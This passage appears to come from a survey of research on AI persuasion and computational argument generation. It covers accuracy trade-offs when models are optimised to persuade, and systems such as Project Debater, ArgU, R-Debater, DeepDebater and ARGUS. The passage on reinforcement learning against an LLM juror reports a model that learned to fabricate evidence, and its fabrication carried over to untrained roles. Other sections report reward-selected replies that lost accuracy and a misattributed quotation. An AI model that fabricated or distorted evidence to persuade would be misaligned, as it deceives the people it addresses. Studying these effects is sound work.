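| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The percentages understate the change, because the number of claims also rose. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If it made 25 claims and 62 per cent were accurate, 9.5 would be inaccurate (25 × 0.38). If it made 10 claims and 78 per cent were accurate, 2.2 would be inaccurate (10 × 0.22). With the information prompt, the participant would therefore hear about twice as many accurate claims (15.5 against 7.8) and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

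Persuasiveness and accuracy also moved in opposite directions when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, made inaccurate claims more than 30 per cent of the time in the second experiment. That rate was about the same as that of an open model with 8 billion parameters, and about 13 points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

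The cause seems to be the developers' own post-training rather than model size. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. Developers' own post-training differs between models, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent in the average condition. Multiplying these averages gives nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

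### Training a model to persuade

Developers can train a model in ways that select for persuasiveness, rather than only prompting it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two training methods on two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

The first method used a reward model, which scores another model's output. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The reward model's score took no account of whether a reply was true, though the model had not been trained to favour falsehoods.

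The second method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The result was nearly the reverse. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points, but persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote many of the example conversations, and the Llama models picked up some of its accuracy along with its style. Whatever the reason, the contrast shows that post-training on persuasive material does not have to reduce accuracy. In these experiments, the loss of accuracy came from choosing each reply for its predicted effect.

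Choosing replies in this way also takes little compute. It raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It did much less for commercial models, adding 0.80 points in the third experiment and nothing measurable in the second. Their replies may have been too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, went further and changed the model itself through reinforcement learning, which has a model try many outputs and strengthens those that earn a high reward. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small open model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger LLM playing the juror. Apart from a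 small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was *μ*₃ − *μ*₀, the juror's final probability of conviction minus the initial one. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence not on it counted as a fabrication.

Training raised the smaller model's average gain against a stubborn juror, who started at a probability of 0.1, from 0.49 to 0.86. Its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also fabricated more when it played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles it had not trained for.

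Some of these fabrications may not have been lies in the ordinary sense. When the researchers asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising the same fabrications. They made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. Training seems to have made the models worse at judging what the evidence supported, as well as more likely to fabricate. The same LLM played the juror and counted the fabrications, so the exact numbers warrant some caution, and human jurors might have responded differently.

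### Does falsehood do the persuading?

Persuasion and inaccuracy rose together in most of these results, which could happen for two reasons. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a writer can invent facts to fit the argument exactly. Or inaccuracy might be a by-product of making many claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the standard information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not make the model more persuasive. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

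However, the test was weak because the model made only slightly more false claims than before. In conversations with ten claims each, an increase of 2.51 percentage points amounts to about one more false claim in every four conversations. Any effect of so few false claims would be hard to detect.

The researchers therefore also compared all the conditions in their experiments, using an equation of this form:

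change in opinion = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

An accurate claim adds *b* to the predicted change, and an inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*. If being false made a claim more persuasive, *c* would be positive, but it was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments. This counts against the idea that false claims persuade better than true ones. It does not mean that false claims have no effect, because if *c* is zero, a false claim persuades as well as a true one.

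In a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. If only accurate claims persuaded people, the second figure should have been higher. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners rarely seemed to notice the difference.

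Other experiments vary the truth of the conclusion instead of the premises. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had LLMs argue for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about science, logic and probability. Arguing for the right answer gave an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Arguing for the wrong answer therefore made the LLMs little less persuasive, but this does not show that it made them more persuasive.

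The Old Bailey trials seem to show the opposite. Wei and colleagues found that fabricating and misrepresenting evidence were among the tactics most closely associated with winning over the juror. But logical appeals were also associated with success. The analysis adjusted for the case, the prompt and the model, but not for the number of claims, so fabrication may have looked effective partly because it added more claims.

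False claims may be no more persuasive than true ones but easier to produce, which would explain both sets of results. Only a limited number of true facts support a given stance, and a model that has to keep adding claims will eventually run short of those it can state accurately. In the trials, this limit was explicit because the list of evidence was fixed. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, giving models more reliable facts, for instance by letting them search outside sources, should reduce the loss of accuracy.

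### The accuracy of newer models

The models tested in the 2025 experiments are well out of date. The closest repeat is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which 1,500 UK adults talked with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra in July 2026. The researchers reused the information prompt, 60 of the opinions and the method of checking claims from the 2025 experiments. Of 12,681 claims, 95.7 per cent counted as accurate, and the average score was 90.3 out of 100. More than half of the claims that failed scored exactly 50, which was the cut-off, and about 2 per cent of all claims scored 20 or below.

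The chatbot was still persuasive. Among participants who saw no label or warning, support for its position rose by 12.6 points over the conversation. This figure is not directly comparable with those from 2025, because earlier chatbots had persuaded people relatively well on the 60 opinions used, and there was no comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. But it does show that a chatbot can shift opinions a good deal while saying mostly true things.

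Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to give more information without the same loss of accuracy. They note that their chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 of the 2025 study. But 0.70 is an average over all the strategies in that study, most of which did not ask for facts. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, which made more than 25 claims per conversation under the same information prompt. The newer chatbot made about 8.5, in conversations with a lower maximum length. It was far more accurate, but it had fewer claims to get right, and nobody knows how accurate it would have been at 25.

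Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested models that made more claims, about 37 per conversation. These included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all with the information prompt. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders in the study, and others were far less accurate. Evidently a model can make many claims without being inaccurate, and recent models are not always accurate.

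Prompting newer models to give information does not always make them more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the information prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive, made little difference to Gemini 3 and made GPT-5 substantially less persuasive. The trade-off seen in 2025 therefore seems to depend on the model and its training.

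The choice of model matters more when a conversation contains more claims. Among 37 claims, a listener hears one or two inaccurate ones if 95.7 per cent are accurate, but about 14 if only 62 per cent are.

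## Composing from existing text, writing freely, and combining the two

One way to keep a system from inventing facts is to have it reuse text that people have written. Some systems rely almost entirely on this method, and their strengths and faults help explain why many later designs combine it with free writing.

### Recycling half a claim

People often reuse arguments. A free speech advocate can make the same objection to a ban on violent video games, internet censorship and limits on advertising. *Claim Synthesis via Predicate Recycling* (Bilu and Slonim, 2016) describes a program that reuses arguments in this way. It takes the predicate of a known claim (the verb and what follows it) and attaches a new subject. For example, it turns a claim that nuclear weapons contribute to stability into "Democratization contributes to stability".

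The program works in three steps:

1. It collects predicates from claims that people had picked out by hand. It keeps claims with exactly one verb, and stores the predicate if it contains a positive or negative word, because such predicates tend to take a side. This gave 1,203 predicates.
2. It ranks the predicates by how close they are in meaning to a new topic. It then makes the topic the subject of each of the closest ones and corrects the verb for singular or plural.
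3. A classifier scores each candidate on 15 features and ranks the ones it accepts.

To compare meanings, the program represents each word as a list of numbers, which is similar for words that occur in similar contexts. If *s*(*w*, *v*) is the similarity of two words, then the similarity of a text with words *w*₁ … *w*ₙ to a text with words *v*₁ … *v*ₘ is

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*(*w*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) + (1/*m*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *s*(*v*ⱼ, *w*ᵢ)

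The program matches every word in each text with its closest counterpart in the other, averages how close the matches are in each direction, and adds the two averages.

The classifier's features favour predicates general enough to apply to other topics, and candidates whose words occur together in Wikipedia. The features also include how often people had accepted or rejected the same predicate on other topics.

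Most candidate claims are bad. Bilu and Slonim generated 28 for each of 67 topics and asked crowd workers which ones were appropriate. Some workers approved even nonsense, so the researchers discarded unreliable workers, along with claims that had too few votes or no clear majority. Of the 955 claims that remained, 40 per cent were good.

The classifier does much better than picking at random. Wachsmuth reports a precision (the share of selected claims that people had accepted) of 0.93 for the top candidate and 0.75 for the top ten. In an IBM version of their paper, Bilu and Slonim give 0.94 for the strictest setting, in which the program offered at most one claim per topic, and only if the classifier had accepted at least half of the candidates. This precision is high partly because the program could skip hard topics, and it offered nothing on 36 of the 67.

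"Good" here means coherent and relevant, and nobody judged whether the claims were true. The workers rejected "Nuclear weapons cause lung cancer", which the program had made from a claim about smoking, and accepted "Democratization contributes to stability", which it had made from a claim about nuclear weapons. The program had no more evidence for the accepted claim than for the rejected one, since any evidence that nuclear weapons contribute to stability has no bearing on democracy. A recycled claim can be traced to the text that supplied its wording, but that text is not a source for its content.

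The method also produces few new ideas. Bilu and Slonim compared 18 accepted claims on three topics with the 94 claims people had already found on those topics, and only five of the 18 seemed new.

### Statements in place of words

Predicate recycling produces single claims. Building a whole argument also requires choosing which statements to use and in what order. In *Computational Argumentation Synthesis as a Language Modeling Task*, El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2019) select and order ready-made statements to form an argument, much as a language model selects and orders words to form a sentence.

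Whole statements rarely recur from one topic to another, so the researchers' model learns which types of statement tend to follow one another. If each type depends only on the one before it, the probability of a sequence of types *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ is *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × *p*(*t*₃ | *t*₂). The model first selects types that suit a rhetorical strategy based on either reasoning or emotion. It then arranges them by their roles in the argument and fills each place with a statement from the pool that fits its neighbours in meaning.

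El Baff and colleagues found that the model could to some extent imitate how people put together arguments for each strategy. But it can only use what is in the pool, so if the pool has no reply to the objection that rescue boats encourage crossings, the model cannot supply one.

### What each method gives up

Composed text is easy to trace, so if a sentence turns out to be false, someone can find the article it came from and see who made the mistake. Wachsmuth suggests that composition may be the more reliable approach, and in 2019 human raters scored retrieved passages above the output of the neural system CANDELA. But composed text reads stiffly. Sentences by different writers differ in tone and repeat one another, and a pronoun can end up referring to the wrong thing. The system also can't produce anything on a subject that its collection doesn't cover.

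Free writing solves these problems. An LLM can argue about a proposal made this morning, answer a particular objection and keep the same tone throughout. But if it writes that "studies show" rescue boats do not attract more crossings, those studies may not exist. Even when the claim is true, the model keeps no record of which training documents it came from.

Hybrid systems try to combine the advantages of composing from existing text and writing freely. They differ mainly in how large a piece of the source they reuse, from a short phrase to a quotation several pages long. The larger the piece, the easier it is for a reader to check the argument against the source.

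### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater mostly reuses whole sentences. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it builds a speech from two stores of text.

The first store is a collection of about 400 million newspaper articles from 2011 to 2018, which the system splits into sentences and indexes in advance. When it receives a motion, the statement for debate, it retrieves sentences likely to contain claims or evidence. It ranks them by the probability that they are relevant arguments and classifies each as for or against. It can also widen the search, so for a motion about the two-party system in the United States, it may look for arguments about multi-party systems.

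The second store holds general arguments, replies, quotations and analogies, all written or edited by people. For example, an argument about black markets suits many motions to ban something. A classifier selects the groups of these texts that fit the motion.

To prepare a rebuttal, the system lists claims that the opponent might make. It then transcribes the opponent's speech, detects which of those claims came up and responds with a stored reply or with a newspaper sentence that supports its own side. A set of rules assembles each speech by removing near-duplicates, grouping the remaining arguments by theme, smoothing the wording and fitting everything into a template.

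Most of the machine's output is therefore text that people had already written. Its checks cover relevance, stance, quality and repetition, but not whether a newspaper sentence is true.

Slonim and colleagues compared opening speeches on 78 motions, with 15 crowd workers judging each speech. The rival systems included two that mainly reused text (an automatic summariser and a search engine for arguments) and two that used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Project Debater scored higher than all of them, but significantly lower than expert human debaters.

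In the same test, the researchers also compared Project Debater with a simpler method, which strung together arguments that the system's search had found and people had confirmed were valid and on the right side. The full system still scored higher, although nobody had checked the arguments it found. Its arrangement and prepared text probably made the difference. However, its win over GPT-2 does not show how it would compare with free writing by a current LLM.

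In a further test, 20 workers read two speeches by Project Debater with a human opponent's speech between them. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the system had performed decently. The average was at least 4 on 50 of the 78 motions and above the neutral 3 on all but three. Slonim said in the Scientific American podcast *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that live audiences in almost all of Project Debater's debates rated the system well above its human opponent for enriching their knowledge. This is unsurprising, since the system could draw on 400 million articles.

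### Phrases in, argument out

*ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023) reuses much smaller pieces. The system takes a topic, a few short phrases, a stance and an argument scheme (a common pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to authority or to consequences). It builds on BART, a language model from about 2020 that is small by today's standards. Saha and Srihari trained it on about 68,000 arguments covering six topics, including the death penalty and school uniforms.

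One version of ArgU first generates a template from the phrases and instructions, with slots for the phrases, and then generates the argument from the template. Given the phrases "mandatory death sentence" and "human rights around the world", an opposing stance, and a scheme based on rules or principles, it produces the template "[A] is a violation of [B]" and then a sentence stating that the mandatory death sentence violates human rights around the world. With a supporting stance, the template becomes "[A] is not a violation of [B]".

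Saha and Srihari call the inputs facts, but phrases like these cannot be true or false. The scheme can also add content that is not in the inputs. When the researchers asked for an appeal to authority with the same two phrases, ArgU wrote that human rights advocates have long wanted to abolish mandatory death sentences. That may well be true, but neither phrase mentions advocates.

Two evaluators rated ArgU's output for 50 test cases. The two-step version scored 4.86 out of 5 for fluency, 3.88 for its use of the input phrases and 4.06 for logic. It took the requested stance in 80 per cent of cases. A version without templates scored almost the same.

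ArgU does not check the finished sentence against the template or the inputs, and some errors reverse the meaning. In one example, the template said that something "has been proven to be effective", but the final sentence said it had been proved "ineffective", and there was no proof for either claim.

Systems for evidence-based counterarguments have a similar weakness. As Saha and Srihari explain, Hua and Wang's 2018 system generates key phrases as talking points before it writes its reply, and CANDELA also works from key phrases. A passage about a study of working mothers might contribute only the phrase "paid maternity leave". The system can then write anything about maternity leave, and a reader cannot tell which passage the reply came from.

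### Learning from earlier debates

*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves whole passages of earlier debates and has an LLM write a new speech from them. The collection contains speeches from 1,000 formal debates in Chinese. An LLM labels each speech with its argument schemes and rates how well the speech uses them, from poor to excellent.

During a debate, R-Debater extracts keywords from what both sides have said, finds earlier speeches that contain them and keeps those closest in meaning. From these it picks the schemes that the debaters used well. Another component restates the opponent's case as simple logical relations, such as "A causes B", and looks for contradictions and unsupported assumptions. The LLM then writes a speech using the retrieved examples and the list of flaws. A judging component checks the speech for stance, relevance and use of the schemes, and sends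 it back for revision until it passes. It does not check whether the speech is true or matches the retrieved material.

Li and colleagues tested R-Debater on 32 other debates. They compared it with a plain LLM, with simple retrieval (which adds the retrieved text to the prompt) and with Agent4Debate, which divides the work among several LLM agents. The table shows automatic scores from 0 to 1 with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The last column shows how often 20 university debaters chose each method's speech as their favourite.

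| Method | Logic | Facts | Debaters' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM | 0.940 | 0.226 | 7.89% |
| Simple retrieval | 0.939 | 0.609 | 0% |
| Agent4Debate | 0.913 | 0.631 | 15.79% |
| R-Debater | 0.997 | 0.627 | 76.32% |

Simple retrieval accounts for almost all of R-Debater's gain on facts. The rest of the design added only 0.018 with GPT-4o, though it added 0.134 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the gain may come from the scoring method, which takes into account the credibility and relevance of the evidence a speech cites. A plain LLM that cites little will therefore score badly even if its speech contains no false claims.

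The debaters, however, never chose the speeches from simple retrieval, and even the plain LLM did better. Adding sources to a prompt is evidently not enough to make a good speech. Removing the argument schemes from a version of R-Debater that used a smaller model lowered its overall score from 0.831 to 0.528, a much larger drop than removing the search for logical flaws caused. The debaters strongly preferred R-Debater, but the percentages are consistent with as few as 38 choices (29, 6 and 3). All the models in the test date from early 2025 or before.

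A fact can change between retrieval and writing. In a debate on whether young employees should challenge workplace culture, R-Debater retrieved a case about Meituan, a Chinese technology company where employee feedback programmes had reportedly improved culture and productivity. In its speech, R-Debater attributed this experience to "many successful companies" instead of one, and left out the name that would have let a listener check the claim.

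### Quoting the evidence in full

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which keeps its sources intact. The system is built for policy debate, an American school and college competition that relies heavily on quoted evidence. Debaters prepare "cards", each with a quotation of up to several pages, a full citation and a "tag", a short statement of what the quotation is supposed to show. DeepDebater searches more than three million cards from real tournaments.

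Teams of LLM agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, handle the separate parts of the case, such as the harm a plan would prevent or why nobody is already preventing it. One agent writes search queries, others choose a card and draft an argument, and a reviewer criticises the result. The cycle repeats until the reviewer approves it or the agents reach a limit. The system reproduces the card word for word, but writes a new tag to introduce it and also writes the replies and cross-examinations.

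Five experienced debate coaches rated parts of cases written by DeepDebater and by people on a scale of 1 to 5. DeepDebater scored higher for quality (4.32 against 3.65), for factual accuracy (4.45 against 3.98) and for how faithfully the tags summarised the cards (4.81 against 4.05). But the coaches saw only three examples from each side at a time, in three rounds of testing.

In 20 simulated debates against human-written material, an LLM judge chose DeepDebater as the winner 85 per cent of the time. A second LLM judge chose it 80 per cent of the time and a third 83 per cent, which is impossible with one verdict per debate. Roush and colleagues did not include a plain LLM in any of these tests, so the results do not show how much of DeepDebater's success comes from its evidence.

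### Where people select or edit

People can also contribute to a hybrid system at different stages. In Project Debater, they prepare text before anyone knows the motion. ArgU can write several arguments from the same phrases, so a user can choose one. For *The Guardian*'s GPT-3 article, editors chose and combined passages after the model had finished. DeepDebater lets a person step in at any stage or deliver any of the speeches.

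None of these projects measured how much the person's contribution improved the argument. Slonim and colleagues' comparison with hand-checked arguments comes closest to doing so. It suggests that checking each piece is not enough to make a good speech unless someone also arranges the pieces. It does not show whether checking makes a speech more accurate, because the crowd workers judged only how good the speech was.

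### One argument from search to citation

Readers can trace an argument from its source to the finished sentence in DeepDebater's published sample debate. The debate is about whether the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union like the EU. The side in favour must show, among other things, that existing arrangements cannot deal with cross-border crime.

1. **Plan.** The agents propose a treaty that would create supranational institutions, meaning bodies with authority across all three countries.
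2. **Search.** They look for cards on why cross-border crime persists. The system often goes through hundreds of cards for a single argument.
3. **Selection.** They choose a card that quotes Earl Anthony Wayne, a career US diplomat, who testified to a Senate committee in January 2018.
4. **Writing.** The LLM introduces the card. It writes that Wayne "testifies that the absence of supranational institutions means that cooperation could break down".
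5. **Citation.** The card follows, with its original tag, the quotation and a web address.

The quotation is real, but Wayne did not say what the LLM attributes to him. He called cooperation with Mexico on border security and crime unprecedented. He warned that it would suffer if the United States withdrew from NAFTA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and he recommended modernising that agreement. The quotation does not mention supranational institutions.

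The argument also describes cooperation "under NAFTA" as current. Roush and colleagues instruct the agents to act as if it were 2022, because the collection ends that year, but a new agreement had already replaced NAFTA in 2020.

The reviewing agent did not prevent either mistake. But a reader can find the first one in a couple of minutes by comparing the sentence with the whole quotation below it. If an LLM had written the same sentence without a card, the reader would have had to locate the testimony first.

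### What retrieval does not fix

The citation in the sentence about Wayne does not support its claim. This example comes from a single debate, and the coaches' rating of 4.81 for faithfulness suggests such errors may be uncommon in DeepDebater's tags. They are still serious, because readers may trust a sentence with a name and a date more than one without a source.

Quotations can also lose their context. In the same debate, DeepDebater cites a report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime to argue that its proposed institutions would improve policing. The report does say that open borders within the EU led to closer police cooperation, but it is about the Balkans, and the same card includes advice against creating "yet another regional law-enforcement body" there. That advice may not apply to North America, because the Balkans already have several such bodies. Still,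 the LLM's introduction leaves it out, and anyone deciding whether to create new institutions would want to know about it.

Some problems start in the collection itself, because competitors choose cards and write tags to win debates. One human-written tag in the sample says that organised crime triggers "every extinction scenario". The article on the card, by Marina Caparini of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes organised crime as an obstacle to public health, a stable economy, a healthy environment and peace, and never mentions extinction. DeepDebater's own introduction cites the institute's experts to support a warning about "extinction-level harms". The LLM probably took the exaggeration from the tag.

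R-Debater's collection has a different weakness, because it consists of what earlier debaters said, and they may have been wrong. One debate speech printed by Li and colleagues includes the unsourced claim that foreign direct investment fell by 38 per cent because of the pandemic. A system that retrieves such a speech can repeat the figure faithfully and still be wrong. Newspapers are usually a better source, but an article from 2011 can be badly out of date.

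These faults weaken the case for hybrids but do not overturn it. R-Debater's scores suggest that retrieval made arguments by older models more factual. The gain may be smaller now that at least one 2026 chatbot gets more than 95 per cent of its claims right, and none of these studies compares a hybrid with the best current models writing freely. Checkable sources remain useful even if the model is usually right, provided that the finished text identifies them, as DeepDebater's does but R-Debater's sentence about "many successful companies" does not.

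One-sided selection is the hardest of these faults for a reader to detect. Project Debater searches for arguments on both sides, but it uses the opposing ones only to prepare its rebuttals. Roush and colleagues warn that cherry-picking from a collection can produce claims that are "factually referenced but misleading". A reader can check every source such an argument cites and find that each supports it, but would have to search the collection for opposing arguments to discover what the system left out.

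## Adjusting an argument to its audience

The premises an argument can safely leave unstated depend on its readers. The case for rescue boats relies on the unstated premise that governments ought to prevent deaths when they can. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to its own citizens may agree that people are drowning and that boats would save them, yet see no reason for the EU to pay. This reader rejects a premise the argument needs, though that doesn't make the argument less sound.

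Adjusting an argument to its audience is an old idea in the theory of argument. *Audience-Aware Argument Generation* (Alshomary, 2023) cites the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's content and approach should depend on the beliefs of the group it is meant to influence.

A writer can adjust an argument's content, framing, style and strategy without changing its conclusion. Content is the choice of premises. Framing is the value or concern that the argument appeals to. For example, the same rescue can be presented as an act of mercy or as a duty under the law of the sea. Style is the tone, such as formal or casual, calm or passionate. Strategy is the method of persuasion, such as telling a story, citing an authority, or conceding an objection before answering it. In practice these overlap, because a new frame often requires different facts.

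A system needs an audience model, a set of information and assumptions about the people it addresses, to make any of these adjustments deliberately. Carenini's house-buying advice system of the 1990s had one, but it covered only what a buyer wanted in a house. Later researchers tried to model what people believe.

### Stances as a stand-in for beliefs

*Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims* (Alshomary, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that takes a topic and a person's stances, and writes a single claim about the topic that fits those stances. The stances are a rough stand-in for the person's beliefs. They come from debate.org, a website where people could say whether they were for or against up to 48 "big issues", such as abortion, the death penalty and environmental protection.

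They built two versions. The more fluent one works like this:

1. For each big issue, the system collects arguments on both sides and finds the words that are much more common on each side than in randomly chosen arguments. It keeps the top 25 for each side. "Choice", for example, is a likely word for supporters of abortion rights.
2. It merges the lists that match the person's stances, *U* = *W*₁ ∪ *W*₂ ∪ … ∪ *W*ₙ, where *W*ᵢ is the word list for the side the person takes on issue *i*.
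3. GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on about 400,000 arguments, writes a claim about the topic. As it writes, the system keeps adjusting the model's internal state to make the words in *U* more likely, while trying to keep the text fluent.

For someone who favours environmental protection, the system wrote that whaling does great harm to the environment. Without the word list, the same model wrote that whaling is a sport because it takes exertion and skill.

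To test the method, the researchers took 90 claims from each source and asked three crowd workers per claim to guess the person's stance on a related big issue. The majority guessed correctly for 44 per cent of the claims written without an audience model and for only 37 per cent of those written with one. Many of the words on the lists were irrelevant or fitted either side, and one claim defended abortion on behalf of someone who opposed it. When the researchers removed the unsuitable words by hand, correct guesses rose to 45 per cent and wrong guesses fell to 26 per cent, compared with 34 per cent wrong without an audience model.

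These differences are small for 90 claims, and the test may have been too hard. The workers guessed correctly for only 42 per cent of the claims that the debate.org users had really written. What someone says about one topic often reveals little about their view of another. Knowing that someone opposes the death penalty also rarely helps in choosing an argument about something else, which is a problem for this kind of audience model. When the researchers paired 200 common topics with the ten most common big issues, they judged 97.4 per cent of the pairs to be unrelated.

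The study also left open whether the claims would persuade anyone, since it tested only whether they sounded like something the person might say.

### Moral values

The group's next study, *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022), replaced stances with moral values and this time had readers judge the effect of the arguments. It used moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge controversial issues by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five and lean somewhat towards the last three.

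The system extends IBM's Project Debater. Its inputs are a topic, a stance and the morals to appeal to.

1. It retrieves sentences about the topic from Project Debater's newspaper collection.
2. A classifier labels each sentence with the morals it appeals to. The system discards sentences that appeal to none, or to any that the user did not ask for, and keeps those likely to contain a claim or evidence.
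3. Project Debater assembles the argument from the sentences with the right stance, much as it does for its debate speeches.

When asked for an argument against globalisation based on loyalty, authority and purity, the system wrote that globalisation weakens nation-states and draws people away from old traditions. When asked for one based on care and fairness, it wrote about harm to indigenous peoples and about gender inequality. The system changes the framing only by changing the content, and doesn't rewrite sentences to express a different value.

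Three strongly liberal and three strongly conservative people read arguments for and against ten propositions. They ranked three versions of each argument from most effective (1) to least effective (3). The table shows the average ranks.

| Version | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| No choice of morals | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 2.17 | 2.23 |

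A campaign that followed the theory would have sent conservatives the version meant to stress loyalty, authority and purity, which they ranked last. But the study did not really test the effect of stressing these values, because that version hardly differed in its moral content from the one in which the system did not choose morals. When two of the researchers marked the moral passages in all the arguments, the three values accounted for 66 per cent of these passages in the first version and 68 per cent in the second. Only the care and fairness version stood out, with 53 per cent of its moral passages about those two values, compared with 32 per cent when the system did not choose morals.

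The results suggest that readers on both sides preferred more care and fairness than newspaper sentences usually show. This is at most a hint, because there were only six readers, and they ranked the arguments but did not report any change of mind.

### Guessing the objections

*ARGUS*, the 2026 system whose planner gives each part of an argument a rhetorical function, needs no data about its readers. Its input is a proposition and a stance. An LLM uses these, and any background it finds on the web, to infer what people who disagree probably think.

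The resulting audience model has two parts. The first lists the positions opponents are likely to hold, the belief or motive behind each, and the themes likely to stir their emotions. The second lists their values in ordinary phrases, such as "desire for personal safety", along with ways to reconcile the argument with values that seem to conflict with it. The planner then attaches an expected objection to each subtopic so the writing module can answer it there.

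In one example, ARGUS had to support the statement that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. The audience model predicted that sceptics would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, in which case examples would do little to persuade them. The planner therefore put a definition first. The finished text explains that a safety algorithm is software that detects danger and reduces harm, then gives examples such as automatic emergency braking.

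GPT-5.4, in the role of a sceptical reader, scored the persuasiveness of each argument from 1 (no change of mind) to 10 (fully persuaded). With GPT-5-mini as the writer, ARGUS averaged 7.75 and a single direct request averaged 7.35. With the weaker Qwen3.5-Flash, the averages were 6.52 and 5.74. Three human annotators who ranked arguments on 30 propositions also put ARGUS first more often than any of the four simpler methods.

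The audience model may account for only a small part of ARGUS's performance. Removing it made the arguments worse, but removing the planner did more damage and removing the final revision did the most. The planner may also use the model poorly. It is designed to use more appeals to emotion and credibility with readers who are likely to resist. On posts from the ChangeMyView forum, however, arguments with a larger share of emotional appeals tended to score lower for persuasion (correlation −0.31). Emotional appeals may have put the simulated reader off, or ARGUS may have used them mostly on posts where any argument would have scored poorly.

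The main test is also circular, because one LLM guesses what sceptics think and another plays the sceptic. If both share a mistaken idea of what opponents of autonomous cars believe, the score will not reveal it. The paper acknowledges that its audience model is plausible but unverified.

### Many adjustments at once

Real requests often combine several adjustments. *ArgGenBench* (Jin, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs handle 803 such instructions on 82 topics. Every instruction sets a topic, a stance and a length, and some include an argument to support or attack. Most add requirements for audience, style, strategy and key points to cover. Instructions have up to nine of these extra requirements, and 4.2 on average.

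GPT-4.1 judged each model's argument against a reference argument for the same instruction. The best of the 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4, won 42.7 per cent of its comparisons, tied 19.4 per cent and lost 37.9 per cent.

LLMs, not people, drafted the references. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a candidate for every instruction, using material from the web and the debate site Kialo. Two graduate students chose the best candidate and revised it where necessary, in 41 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 had drafted 60.3 per cent of the chosen texts, so it was mostly being compared with its own drafts, written with outside material and then selected and sometimes edited. When the researchers gave it the same kind of outside material, it won 45.2 per cent of comparisons and lost 32.2 per cent.

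Length also affected the score. Arguments outside the required range lost automatically, and about 14 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's arguments lost this way. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best models now.

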